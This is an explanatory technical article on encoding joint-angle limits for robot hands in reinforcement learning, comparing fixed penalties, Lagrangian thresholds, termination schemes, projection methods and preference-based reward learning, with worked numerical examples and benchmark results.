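# Encoding joint-angle limits and other safety constraints as preferences in learned robot control

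## What is a joint-angle limit, and what does it mean to train a robot on preferences?

Reinforcement learning produces a robot's controller by trial and error. A program tries movements, usually in a simulator, receives a score after each one for progress on the task, and adjusts itself to raise later scores. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using it to train simulated robot hands to catch a flying object and to open a bottle. The process doesn't protect the robot from damage unless someone builds that protection in. One of the simplest protections is a joint-angle limit, which bounds how far a joint may bend, and engineers have several ways of including it in training. Some write the limit down as a number. Others ask people to watch two stretches of robot behaviour and pick the better one, and a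 program then uses many such choices to infer a score it can maximise.

### The joint and its two limits

A joint is the place where two rigid parts of a robot meet and one turns relative to the other. The joint angle measures how far it has turned from a neutral position. The Shadow Hand, a commercial robot hand made by the British company Shadow Robot, copies the shape and size of a man's hand and has 24 joints. Shadow Robot's *Shadow Dexterous Hand Technical Specification* (2022) lists 20 modules in the base of the hand, each with its own motor, gearbox and force sensor. According to Chen and colleagues, 20 pairs of cords, called tendons, move the joints, with the two cords in each pair pulling in opposite directions, and the remaining four joints have no drive of their own.

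Every such joint has a mechanical stop, the angle at which the hardware physically blocks further movement. The stop must withstand impact. Schneider Electric's *Product Overview of Mechanical Limit Stops* describes one that can halt an industrial robot at its nominal load and speed by absorbing the kinetic energy of the moving axis. The operator can also set an operating limit, a tighter angle that the joint should stay within in normal use. KUKA (2015), the German robot maker, builds such limits into its arms as software. When an axis passes its limit, the controller brakes the arm while the motors remain under control, before the mechanical parts are damaged. KUKA classes these limits as protection for the machine only, not for people.

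The gap between the operating limit and the mechanical stop gives the joint room to brake, among other things. A joint that turns at 100° per second and can decelerate at 500° per second squared travels another 10° before it comes to rest. If the operating limit were right at the mechanical stop, the joint would start braking too late to avoid hitting it.

Repeatedly hitting its stops creates maintenance problems for a robot. ABB's *Product manual* (2022) for the IRB 120, a small industrial arm, tells technicians to inspect the stops regularly and replace any that are bent, loose or damaged, and warns that collisions with a stop can shorten the life of the gearboxes. The manual's procedure for adjusting a drive belt includes moving the arm until it reaches a stop, so a slow touch is evidently acceptable. The damage comes from impact, and the energy of an impact grows with the square of the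 speed.

A tendon-driven finger can also be damaged if the motor keeps pulling after the finger reaches its stop. The motor cannot turn, so its current becomes heat, and the tendon and gears stay under tension for as long as the command lasts. (ABB's note concerns an arm with gearboxes. Applying it to a finger's tendons is an inference from mechanics, not a measured wear rate.) Some hands reduce this problem by yielding when something pushes on a finger. Shadow Robot's *Shadow DEX-EE specifications* (2026) describes a newer hand that does this with a force-control loop in each motor unit, running 10,000 times a second. Joint limits also depend on the particular hardware, and this hand's base joint moves 50° either way.

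### One finger joint, limited to 10°

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of simulated tasks for training robots under safety rules, includes a task that restricts one joint of the Shadow Hand. The joint, joint 4 of the forefinger, is at the base of the finger and swings it sideways. It can move from −20° to 20°, the same range that Shadow Robot's *Ranges* gives for the Lite version of the hand, but the safety task allows only −10° to 10°.

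The 10° limit looks like a benchmark designer's convention rather than a rating of what the finger can withstand. The task's documentation, Safety-Gymnasium's *ShadowHandOverSafeJoint(Multi-Agent)*, cites the real characteristics of the hand as the reason for the limit but gives no load or wear figure to support it. In a companion task, Ji and colleagues restrict two forefinger joints, which can bend from 0° to 90°, to between 22.5° and 67.5°. Both this limit and the 10° limit are exactly the middle half of the joint's range.

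In the task, two Shadow Hands with fixed bases face each other, palms up. A ball drops at a random spot near the right hand, which has to grasp and throw it. Rolling the ball across or touching the other hand does not count. The left hand has to catch the ball and bring it to a target.

The *policy* is the learned function that turns what the robot senses into its next action. Strictly, it gives a probability for each possible action in each situation. Here its inputs include the position of the ball and the angle, speed and force of all 24 joints in a hand, and its outputs are commands for the 20 driven joints. The finger task builds on a simulator by Chen and colleagues, in which the policy issues a command 30 times a second and a faster low-level controller carries it out. A *trajectory* is the full record of states and actions in one attempt, and a *segment* is a shorter stretch of it.

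The *task reward* is the number that measures progress on the task, with safety left out. For the hand-over task Safety-Gymnasium computes it at each step as

reward = exp(−0.2 × (α × distance + rotation))

where "distance" is how far the ball is from its goal, "rotation" is how far its orientation is off, and α is a constant that balances the two. A ball exactly on target earns 1. If the weighted error in the inner bracket is 5, the reward drops to e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

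The *cost* is a separate number that measures unsafe behaviour. For this joint it could hardly be simpler:

cost = 1 if the angle of joint 4 lies outside −10° to 10°, and 0 otherwise.

An attempt in which the finger spends 12 steps outside the range has a total cost of 12. The total is the same whether the finger spends those steps at 11° or at 20°, where it presses against the stop, and the speed at which it reaches the stop makes no difference. These differences matter a great deal for the gearbox and the tendon. Because the cost only counts steps that break the rule, it tracks wear only as well as the rule does.

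### Why the task reward alone does not keep the finger in

The formula for the task reward contains no joint angle. The policy receives the angle as an input, but two throws that deliver the ball equally well earn the same reward, even if the forefinger stayed at 3° in one and swung out to 19° in the other. If spreading the finger to 18° makes the throw slightly more accurate, training makes that movement more likely, and no term in the reward discourages it. If the angle makes no difference to the throw, the finger's position after training depends on chance and the starting settings. The policy may not use every angle the finger can reach, but nothing in the reward keeps the finger within 10°, so only the joint's stop limits how far it can spread.

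Most of the evidence that this happens in practice comes from other limits. Ji and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train policies on task reward alone in 26 single-robot tasks, then measured the cost against a common threshold. The cost exceeded the threshold in all 26, by factors of about 1.3 to 38. It averaged roughly 30 times the threshold in the six tasks that set a speed limit for a walking, hopping or swimming robot, and nearer 8 times in the other 20, where the robot had to move around hazards, walls and fragile objects. The difference makes sense, because in the speed tasks going faster earns the reward and also brings the robot closer to breaking the limit. A forefinger throwing a ball probably has less to gain from breaking its joint-angle limit than a runner has from breaking its speed limit, so one should not expect a factor of 30 there.

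There is one direct comparison for the finger, reported without figures. Geng, Ji and colleagues (2025) used the same joint limits in *ReDMan*, a simulation platform for safe manipulation with robot hands. On the task that limits three forefinger joints at once, they found that a version of PPO with a cost limit performed about as well as plain PPO, at a lower cost. So the policy trained only on reward was spending more time outside the allowed range than the task required. This is encouraging for protecting hardware, because that behavior could be reduced with little loss of performance.

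The obvious remedy is to give the training program the cost as well as the reward, and have it maximise reward while keeping expected cost at or below a threshold. This requires someone who can specify the cost explicitly.

### Learning from comparisons

Preference learning trains a robot from judgements about which behaviour is better, instead of from a reward formula. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) give several reasons for using it. Designers often do not know the right trade-off between two goals, such as a clean throw and a rested finger, so they try different weightings until the behaviour looks right. They may also want to rule out some event entirely, but an infinitely negative reward breaks the usual algorithms, so they choose a large finite penalty somewhat arbitrarily. A person who cannot specify the weight or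 the penalty may still be able to say which of two attempts is better.

The procedure starts with a policy that produces some behavior, even if it is poor. The program runs the policy, records trajectories, and cuts out two segments of equal length, say two seconds each, or 60 steps at 30 commands a second. A person watches both and picks one, and the program stores the two segments and the choice. The person doesn't give a grade, a reason, or an angle. Because people make mistakes and contradict themselves, Wirth and colleagues treat each choice as a draw from a probability distribution, not as a fact about which segment is better.

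Next the program needs a score that explains the choices. It sets up a function, nowadays a neural network, that takes the state and action at one step and puts out a number, and it adds these numbers up over the segment. To connect scores with choices it uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

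P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Dividing top and bottom by e^(score of A) gives a form that is easier to read:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two segments' scores. If segment A scores 4 and segment B scores 3, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 88% when A scores 2 points higher, and about 95% when A scores 3 points higher.

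Fitting means adjusting the network to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The program does this by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each choice. If A scores 1 higher than B, this penalty is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B, so answers that contradict the current scores change the network more than answers that confirm them.

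A reward learned from people's preferences can include a joint limit that nobody wrote down. Suppose two segments both show a clean throw, but the forefinger stays within 8° in one and swings to 17° in the other. Before any fitting, the two have similar scores. The person picks the 8° throw. Since the angle is the main difference between the segments, fitting lowers the score of states with the finger at 17°. After many such pairs, the fitted reward drops somewhere between the angles people accepted and those they rejected. If the pairs contain nothing between 8° and 17°, where the reward drops within that gap depends on how the network interpolates, not on human judgement. If every pair in the data differs mainly in where the ball landed, the angle may not affect the score at all.

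In the last step, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the fitted reward, as it would on a hand-written one. The new policy's different behavior gives people new segments to compare, so the cycle can repeat. Some projects run it once on a fixed dataset, while others keep collecting comparisons and have to decide which pairs are worth a person's time. Wirth and colleagues also describe methods that adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, without fitting a reward.

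Researchers had tried versions of this since at least 2011, but the standard form dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips a second or two long, fitted a neural network to the choices with the formula above, and used the network to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. They wanted to teach behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to specify, not to enforce joint limits. Their best-known example is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot.

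### When a limit should travel as a preference

Unlike a backflip, a joint limit seems easy to specify but rather hard to see. On a finger 10 cm long, one degree at the base joint moves the fingertip by about 1.7 mm, and few people will reliably tell a 10° swing from an 11° one in a short clip of a hand throwing a ball. The joint's sensor measures the difference at every step. If the manufacturer's data sheet or the operator supplies the limit, one line of code computes the constraint violation exactly, while a thousand preference comparisons would yield only an approximation. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications* lists joint limits among the physical constraints that can be expressed analytically, which a learning robot can exploit. Geng and colleagues suggest that for limits on the robot's own state, conventional methods such as model predictive control,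 which plans ahead with a physical model, perform better and more stably. That may well be right, although their results for the joint tasks include eight learning algorithms and no such controller.

The Bradley–Terry model has its own weaknesses when used to represent limits. Adding the same amount to every segment's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no zero point that separates safe from unsafe. The scores are also finite. If the fitted reward takes off 3 points for swinging the finger to 17°, a throw that gains 4 points elsewhere still scores higher, and the policy will learn that throw. One reason for turning to preferences was to rule some behaviour out no matter what else it gains, but the fitted reward has the same problem here as a hand-written penalty. Wirth and colleagues also observe that comparisons involving high-risk behaviour might deserve extra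 weight where accidents are at stake. They note that the methods available in 2017 all weighted every comparison equally, so a choice between an unstrained finger and a strained one would count no more than a choice between two slightly different catches.

The limit in a data sheet describes how far a joint can go, but how far it should go may also depend on its load, its speed, the positions of neighbouring joints and wear. Schneider Electric's stop, for example, is rated for a nominal load and speed. In the DEX-EE hand, five motors drive the four joints of each finger through tendons, and Shadow Robot has to calculate the tendon forces from the joint torques, so the strain on one tendon need not follow from the angle of one joint. The cost function of the finger task treats a forefinger at 15° the same whether the hand is empty or holding a heavy object, though somebody who repairs the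 hand probably would not.

Even manufacturers do not give explicit numbers for every limit. ABB's manual puts some conditional limits into a table. Its example for a cold start begins with three work cycles at 100 mm a second and raises the speed in stages. There is no such table for the cables inside the arm. The manual calls for inspecting them "regularly", at intervals that depend on the working environment and the pattern of movement, with shorter intervals when the cables bend more sharply, but it gives no angle or number of hours. An experienced technician could very likely watch two motions and pick the one that is harder on the cables without being able to state the rule behind the choice. In such cases, comparisons can capture knowledge that a formula would leave out, provided that the people making them have that knowledge.

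An operator can also combine the two. If the finger must stay within 10°, the operator can encode that limit as a cost function and still ask a technician which of two throws within the limit is gentler on the hand.

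## How is a limit trained into a policy when its number is known?

Once an operator has written the forefinger's 10° limit as a cost function, engineers can train the policy to respect it in four main ways. They subtract a penalty from the reward, set a threshold on the cost and let training find the penalty, end the attempt when the joint leaves its range, or correct the policy after each update so that it satisfies the limit again. When the number is known, learning from comparisons is worth the effort only if it works about as well as these methods.

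### A fixed penalty

The simplest encoding changes the reward at each step to

reward − λ × cost

where λ is a weight that the designer picks before training. Suppose that spreading the finger wide adds 4 points of task reward over an attempt and puts the joint outside its range for 12 steps. With λ = 0.2 the penalty comes to 2.4, so the wide throw still pays. With λ = 0.5 it comes to 6, and the policy does better by keeping the finger in. The break-even weight is 4/12, or about 0.33, but the designer can't compute it in advance, because nobody knows how much a wide throw gains until some policy has learned to make one.

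A penalty weight that works for one robot may fail on another. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots to move while limiting motor torque (not joint angle) to prolong the motors' life. The target was an average torque below 25%. A weight of 0.1 cut the torque of the four-legged Ant from 36.7% to 16.6% and kept 77% of its reward. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the same weight cut torque to 13.9% but also cut the reward from 2,989.5 to −0.4, so the robot had more or less stopped running. Humanoid and Swimmer stayed over the limit, at 28.5% and 32.8%.

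### A threshold, and a weight that adjusts itself

The designer can instead state how much violation is acceptable and leave the weight to the training program. This is the *constrained problem*:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the threshold. The standard solution folds the limit into a single objective,

L = expected total reward − λ × (expected total cost − d)

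and treats the weight λ, now called the *Lagrange multiplier*, as something to learn. The program adjusts the policy to make L larger. It also runs batches of attempts, measures their average cost, and changes the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

where η is a small step size. With a threshold of 30 and η = 0.01, a batch that averages 50 steps outside the range raises λ by 0.2, and a batch that averages 25 lowers it by 0.05. The term λ × d does not depend on the policy, so at any given moment the policy is training on reward − λ × cost, exactly as it would with a fixed penalty. But the weight now keeps rising while the finger is outside too much, and it falls back towards zero if the policy satisfies the limit anyway. Tessler and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to a policy within the limit under certain conditions. One condition is that the multiplier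 changes more slowly than the policy, which gives the policy time to respond to each weight.

On five of the six robots Tessler and colleagues tested, the learned multiplier brought average torque to between 24% and 26.7%, with no tuning for the individual robot. HalfCheetah kept a reward of 1,547.1. Three of the six finished slightly over the 25% limit, which they call near feasible. The learned multiplier can also greatly reduce performance when the policy would have met the limit without it. With no penalty, the two-legged Walker had an average torque of 24.6%, already inside the limit, and a reward of 3,364.1. With the learned multiplier, it finished at 25.2% and 591.6. Perhaps torque was high early in training, the multiplier rose in response, and the policy got stuck in a cautious gait.

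The operator can supply the 10° limit, but someone still has to decide how many steps outside it the constrained problem should tolerate, and no data sheet contains that number. Zero, the obvious choice, is very hard to train for because a policy keeps trying random variations as it learns. The threshold also applies to the average across attempts. If half the attempts spend 0 steps outside the limit and the other half spend 60, the average is 30 and the policy satisfies a threshold of 30.

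Geng and colleagues tested eight algorithms in simulation for the constrained problem on the finger. Both tasks in the table use the ball hand-over, with the same reward and a 0-or-1 cost. One task limits only joint 4 and has a threshold of 30. The other limits three forefinger joints, counts a step as a violation if any of them is outside its range, and has a threshold of 40.

| Algorithm | How it handles the limit | One joint: reward | One joint: cost (≤ 30) | Three joints: reward | Three joints: cost (≤ 40) |
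|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | Lagrange multiplier | 22.44 | 71.15 | 17.4 | 27.69 |
| TRPO-Lag | Lagrange multiplier, with a cap on each policy change | 3.83 | 10.77 | 3.62 | 36.02 |
| CPPO-PID | Lagrange multiplier steered by a feedback controller | 5.21 | 28.54 | 3.63 | 29.41 |
| CPO | approximates the limit at every update and stays inside it | 6.18 | 29.54 | 4.57 | 32.41 |
| FOCOPS | computes an ideal update, then fits the policy to it | 19.79 | 33.45 | 13.89 | 39.68 |
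| P3O | penalty that switches on above the threshold | 21.9 | 31.34 | 21.93 | 40.54 |
| PCPO | projection | 3.08 | 70.15 | 3.08 | 70.15 |
| IPO | penalty that grows steeply near the threshold | 3.01 | 69.21 | 3.12 | 69.23 |

(PCPO's entries for the two tasks agree to the second decimal, which looks like a copying slip, so its row deserves little weight.)

On the single-joint task, the three algorithms that stayed within the threshold earned rewards between 3.83 and 6.18, while the three that handled the ball well all exceeded it. P3O and FOCOPS exceeded it by 1.34 and 3.45 steps, which an operator could probably correct by training against a slightly lower threshold. PPO-Lag's count was more than twice the threshold. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, run the same tasks with attempts of 75 steps. If the attempts in the table were equally long, the finger was outside its range about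 95% of the time under PPO-Lag, and could be outside it 40% of the time even under a policy that met the threshold.

The three-joint results show that good throws are possible under the 10° limit, although the algorithms failed to find them in the single-joint task. Every step at which joint 4 is outside its range counts as a violation in both tasks, so a policy's cost on the single-joint task can never exceed its cost on the three-joint task. The policy that PPO-Lag learned with three joints limited had a cost of 27.69 and a reward of 17.4. Moved unchanged to the single-joint task, it would satisfy the threshold of 30 and earn nearly three times as much reward as any compliant policy that the algorithms found there. Geng and colleagues attribute much of the algorithms' failure to the multiplier, which depends heavily on its starting value and step size. If the steps are too small, the policy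 may not get inside the limit before training ends, and if they are too large, the cost swings up and down.

### Ending the attempt

The training program can end an attempt as soon as a violation occurs, instead of penalizing the violation. The policy then loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. This works only if rewards are never negative, since otherwise ending early might increase the total reward. The hand-over reward is always positive, so the method can be used for the finger task.

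*CaT* (Constraints as Terminations), by Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), found that the strict version, in which any violation ends the attempt, can stop learning altogether. Solo-12, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints, was trained this way under more than 60 constraints, and its policy earned a reward of zero. The paper's explanation is that an untrained robot is always violating some constraint, so it never receives any feedback to learn from. The danger is presumably smaller for a single finger joint that starts near 0°.

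Their remedy is to end the attempt with a probability that grows with the size of the violation. For each constraint,

probability = p × (violation / largest recent violation)

where p is a ceiling that the designer sets and the fraction never goes above 1. The largest of these probabilities across all constraints applies. The simulated robot doesn't actually stop. The program just multiplies the reward at that step and all later ones by one minus the probability. Take the finger with p = 0.25 and a largest recent violation of 8°. At 12° the joint is 2° over, the probability is 0.0625, and the policy keeps about 94% of its future reward. At 18° it keeps 75%, and if the finger stays there for five steps, it keeps about 24%. Unlike the 0-or-1 cost, this gives the policy a reason to prefer 12° to 18°, and a reason to come back.

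Chane-Sane and colleagues raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for most constraints and set it at 1 for a few that the robot should never violate, such as not hitting anything with its knees. On flat ground in simulation, the policy exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, while their version of P3O exceeded it 8% of the time and earned less reward. On the real robot, over stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body, the policy succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. The constraints included a hip-angle limit of 0.2 radians (about 11.5°), close to the finger's 10°, but the reported violation rates are for torque. The hip limit applied only on flat ground, whereas a limit that protects hardware would have to apply everywhere. When the team kept the hip limit and the other posture rules active on all terrain, success dropped to 34.4%,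 because a robot climbing onto a platform has to tilt and spread its legs.

### Correcting the policy after each update

Projection handles the two aims in separate steps. The program first improves the policy for reward alone. It then looks for the policy that satisfies the limit and whose action probabilities are closest to those of the improved policy. In the finger task, the first step might spread the finger wider to improve the throw, and the second would pull it back in while changing the rest of the throw as little as possible.

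*MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this scheme for robot hands. Nobody knows the full set of policies that satisfy a limit, so the second step has to be approximate. It reduces a weighted sum of the expected costs plus a penalty for moving away from the improved policy. Like a Lagrange multiplier, each weight rises while its cost is above target and falls when the cost is below it. The method therefore still needs adaptive weights and step sizes that someone must choose, but it avoids trading reward directly against cost within one update. It also aims for 90% of the cost threshold, a margin that would have covered P3O's small miss in the single-joint task.

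### Total cost and cost at each moment

All the thresholds so far are *cumulative limits*, which bound the total cost over an attempt. With a 0-or-1 cost and a threshold of 35, the joint may spend 35 steps, a little over a second, outside its range, no matter how far outside it goes. A *state-wise limit*, which has to hold at every moment, is closer to what an operator usually means by a joint limit, but the standard algorithms are designed for limits on totals over an attempt.

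Zhou and colleagues convert one into the other by keeping a running maximum. The program records the highest cost so far in the attempt, and at each step it counts only the amount by which the current cost exceeds that record. For an attempt with costs 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3:

| Step | Cost | Highest cost before this step | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
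| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The increments sum to 0.5, the largest cost in the attempt. Bounding their sum therefore bounds the largest cost, so any algorithm that can handle a cumulative limit can handle this one. The policy needs the running maximum as an extra input, because the increment at a given finger angle depends on earlier costs.

A limit on the expected maximum cost needs a cost that measures severity. With a 0-or-1 cost, the maximum is 1 in any attempt where the finger leaves its range, so the expected maximum is the share of attempts that contain a violation, and a threshold of 1 would exclude nothing. Zhou and colleagues replaced the 0-or-1 cost with a continuous one that reflects how serious a violation is. They set the state-wise threshold at 1 and the cumulative threshold at 35, which is therefore an amount of accumulated severity and not a number of steps.

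Neither threshold makes the other unnecessary. Over 75 steps, a constant cost of 0.9 stays under the state-wise limit of 1 but adds up to 67.5. A single step with a cost of 5 breaks that limit but adds little to the total. Zhou and colleagues work out that the state-wise limit is enough on its own if it is at most (1 − γ) times the cumulative threshold, where γ is the factor by which training discounts each later step. With their γ of 0.998 and a cumulative threshold of 35, the state-wise limit could be at most 0.07, far below the 1 they used.

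They tested the method on five of Geng's tasks, including the single-joint and three-joint limits, and compared it with three other algorithms that they had adapted to handle both thresholds. On the two hand-over tasks, several of the other algorithms reached similar final performance, but they needed more training or fluctuated more. The method's advantage was clearer when one hand threw the ball from a vertical position, and clearest in grasping. For limits on the finger, the choice of algorithm seems to affect the speed and smoothness of training more than the final performance.

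They also removed each limit in turn. With only the cumulative limit, the policy kept its total cost under control but had more violations at individual steps. A cumulative limit does little to prevent brief violations because they add little to the total. For example, a finger that hits its stop once per throw adds very little to a total of 35, even though this is the event most likely to damage the gearbox. With only the state-wise limit, violations at individual steps fell, but the policy learned the task more slowly and less steadily. The comparison covers two simulated tasks and presents its results as training curves, so the size of the effect is hard to state, though its direction is as expected.

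Even the state-wise limit bounds an average, taken over the worst moments of many attempts. Zhou and colleagues partly make up for this by adjusting the weight according to the 95th percentile of the worst moments instead of their mean, but one throw in twenty could still be worse than that. Their grasping policy also grasped the object on a real arm and hand, but they did not measure joint violations in this demonstration.

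### Keeping track of the budget during an attempt

A cumulative limit works like a budget, and a policy may use most of it early. If the finger has used 28 of its 30 units by the time the ball leaves the hand, only 2 remain for the rest of the attempt. Yu and colleagues make use of this during training with a method called Residual-Budget Guide Arbitration. It starts with a guide policy trained on a million recorded steps of earlier behaviour. A new policy then learns by trial and error, and both policies propose an action at each step in the early part of an attempt.

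The program subtracts the cost so far from the threshold to get the remaining budget. It also estimates the further cost of each proposal, assuming the new policy takes over afterwards. The guide's action goes ahead if its estimate fits within the budget and exceeds the new policy's estimate by no more than a set margin, which is 1 in the experiments. Suppose the attempt has used 22 of 30 units, so 8 remain, and the new policy's proposal has an estimated further cost of 5.5. A guide action estimated at 6 goes ahead. One estimated at 7 fits the budget but is rejected because it exceeds the new policy's estimate by 1.5. If neither proposal fits the budget, the program picks the one with the lower estimate.

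Yu and colleagues compared this method with six alternatives on four joint-range tasks, again with a continuous cost and a threshold of 30. The alternatives included training from scratch and continuing to train the guide. The method kept the cost close to the threshold and earned higher rewards and success rates than the alternatives. When they switched off only the budget rule, the policy took longer to get within the limit. The rule did not reduce reward.

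The benefit is mostly safer training. The guide's role shrinks steadily and ends after 40,000 of the 100,000 training rounds. The new policy then acts alone under an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, and the finished policy does not use the budget. Safer training would matter a lot on a physical hand, where every violation strains a real joint. But the joint-range experiments were in simulation. The hardware trial, in which a different arm and hand grasped a cube, showed that the policy transfers but did not measure how well a joint limit held.

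### Constraints in place of reward terms

The clearest hardware measurement of a joint-angle limit comes from legged robots. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot. Their main aim was to save engineers' time. Designers usually use many reward terms, many of them penalties for things like excessive joint speed, and spend weeks or months balancing the weights. The earlier controllers listed in the paper used between 6 and 14 terms. Kim and colleagues kept three, for following the commanded speed, reducing torque and moving smoothly, and turned the rest into 11 constraints.

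For the joint-angle constraint, each of the 12 joints adds 1/12 to the cost whenever it is outside its range, so the average cost is the share of joint readings that are out of range. The threshold was 0.025, or 2.5%. To enforce it, the program adds a term to the objective:

log(threshold − expected cost) / t

where t is a constant that sets how sharply the term acts. As the cost approaches the threshold, the logarithm heads towards minus infinity, and each halving of the remaining gap doubles the pressure to turn back. Well inside the limit the term has almost no effect. (This acts on the policy's average cost during training. Barrier functions that restrict a running robot's individual actions are a separate tool.)

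IPO, which appears in the table of finger results, uses the same logarithm and did badly on both hand-over tasks. Geng and colleagues point out that the method needs a starting policy that already satisfies the limit, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. Kim and colleagues get around this with a temporary threshold. While the policy's cost is above the real threshold, the program sets the temporary one just above the current cost and lowers it as the policy improves. With that change and the same settings for every robot, all seven robots satisfied the joint-angle constraint in simulation, with between 1.1% and 1.9% of readings out of range. The modified version would be worth testing on the finger task.

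The team then ran Raibo, one of the four-legged robots, outdoors and recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data. Its joint-angle cost was 0.007, meaning 0.7% of readings were out of range, or about 10 seconds per joint on average. This is good evidence that a limit trained in simulation can hold on a real machine over rough ground. The cost records only whether a joint was out of range, not by how much.

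The team compared constraints with penalties in simulation. They first tuned a conventional controller with 12 reward terms until it worked well on Raibo, then used the same reward to train a controller for Anymal C, a robot about twice as heavy. The new controller followed commands poorly and used hip angles far from the normal stance, because the term that had kept Raibo's joints near that stance was too weak on the heavier robot. The version with constraints performed similarly on both robots. Tessler's fixed weights had the same weakness as the penalties here. The effect of a penalty weight depends on the size of the other reward terms, whereas a range in degrees means the same thing on both robots.

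Kim and colleagues also describe tuning a robot to walk without bumping its body, slipping or losing its trot. With penalties, this took nine rounds of training, partly because fixing one problem disturbed another, and they had to raise the weight on body contact from 1 to 10,000 before it worked. With constraints, it took three rounds, one per problem. Kim and colleagues are not neutral judges of their own method, but their explanation is convincing. An engineer can guess a sensible limit on foot slip in metres per second but has no comparable way to guess a weight.

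*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) sets the reward to zero and defines the task with constraints alone, each with its own Lagrange multiplier. The task was for Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs, to stand up from a random pose. At the last step, every hip angle had to be within 0.001 radians of its target and every knee extension within a millimetre. Other constraints prohibited the robot from falling over, touching the floor with its body or finishing at a tilt, and limited its hip speed to 2 radians per second.

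A limit can apply at one chosen moment or throughout an attempt, and it can restrict either the probability of an event or the average of a quantity. The finger's operating limit would be a limit on the probability of an event throughout the attempt. The final pose is a limit on a quantity at one moment, so it doesn't restrict how the robot moves its legs on the way up. Any violation of the hip-speed limit ended the attempt. This strict rule did not prevent learning, perhaps because training began from poses close to upright and gradually moved on to harder ones.

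The policy reached the standing pose in simulation, and later on the real robot without further training. None of five hand-written reward functions achieved this, although Ishihara and colleagues do not claim that no reward function could. The method suits standing up, which is either done or not done, better than throwing a ball. Once a policy satisfies every constraint, training does not push it to improve, so a throw that lands just inside the tolerance counts the same as a perfect one.

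Both teams needed someone to supply the allowed ranges. Kim and colleagues could often read them automatically from the file that describes a robot's joints. But for the hips of Atlas, a two-legged robot, they watched online videos of it walking, judged how the movement should look, and set a range in degrees by hand to stop it from spreading its legs too far to the sides.

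## How can one comparison speak for both the task and the limit?

A technician who watches two throws can say which was better overall, without separately judging which was more accurate and which was easier on the finger. This *overall preference* is the simplest way to get a limit into a learned reward, because people give one answer per pair and one reward model learns from all the answers. *CHOP* (2026) uses overall preferences for robot navigation. Its eight annotators compared possible paths drawn over the robot's camera view and picked the "safer or more appropriate" one, which left each annotator free to weigh safety against progress. The comparison data excluded pairs that an annotator marked "both bad".

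In research, a program often replaces the technician. This *scripted labeller* computes a hidden score for each behaviour and picks the behaviour with the higher score, sometimes with deliberate mistakes. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates a group of users this way, each with their own weights on three behaviour features.

### The exchange rate inside an overall preference

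For the finger, the simplest score that covers both concerns is

score = total task reward − w × steps outside the range

Here w is the amount of task reward that makes up for one step outside the limit. It works like the weight in a fixed penalty, except that people imply it through their choices instead of writing it down.

Suppose throw A earns 10 and keeps the finger in range, while throw B earns 12 but spends 5 steps out of range. B's score is 12 − 5w, so the two tie at w = 0.4. At w = 1, B scores 7, which is 3 less than A. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that people will prefer A with probability 0.95. Conversely, if technicians pick A in 95% of such pairs, the fitted w is about 1.

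Only pairs in which one option does better on the task and the other does better on the limit reveal much about w. If B had earned 8 instead of 12, people who ignored the finger completely would still pick A 88% of the time.

Now suppose B's throw improves until it earns 20, with the finger moving exactly as before. At w = 1, B scores 15 against A's 10, and the model predicts a preference for B with probability above 0.99. Raising w to 3 makes A score higher again, but a throw with 5 steps outside the limit would still beat A if it earned more than 25. In general, B wins once it earns over 5w more than A, so for any finite weight, enough task reward outweighs the violation. This is fine if the operator thinks of a moment at 11° as slight wear that can be traded for a better throw, but wrong if the operator meant that the finger must never cross the limit.

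The hand-over reward is always between 0 and 1 per step, so an attempt of 75 steps can earn at most 75 points, and any penalty w above 75 ranks every finished attempt with a violation below every one without. Training can still favour a policy that risks violations, because the policy has to act before it knows how the attempt will turn out. Suppose w = 75 and a faster throw gains 2 points but has a 2% chance of one step outside the limit. The expected penalty is 1.5 points, so training will favour the faster throw.

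Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the strict version as an axiom called Safety First, which says that any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any safe alternative. They show that no single score can represent such preferences. It takes two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward, and the reward counts only when the probabilities are equal. Applied literally, this would be impractical, because two policies on a real hand will almost never have exactly the same probability of a violation, and so the quality of the throw would almost never matter.

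### Labels that put safety first

Whoever collects the labels can impose a milder version of this order. Under *safety-first labelling*, a safe behaviour always ranks above an unsafe one, and task performance matters only when both are safe. *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) used this rule for robot controllers, ranking every unsafe action below every safe one.

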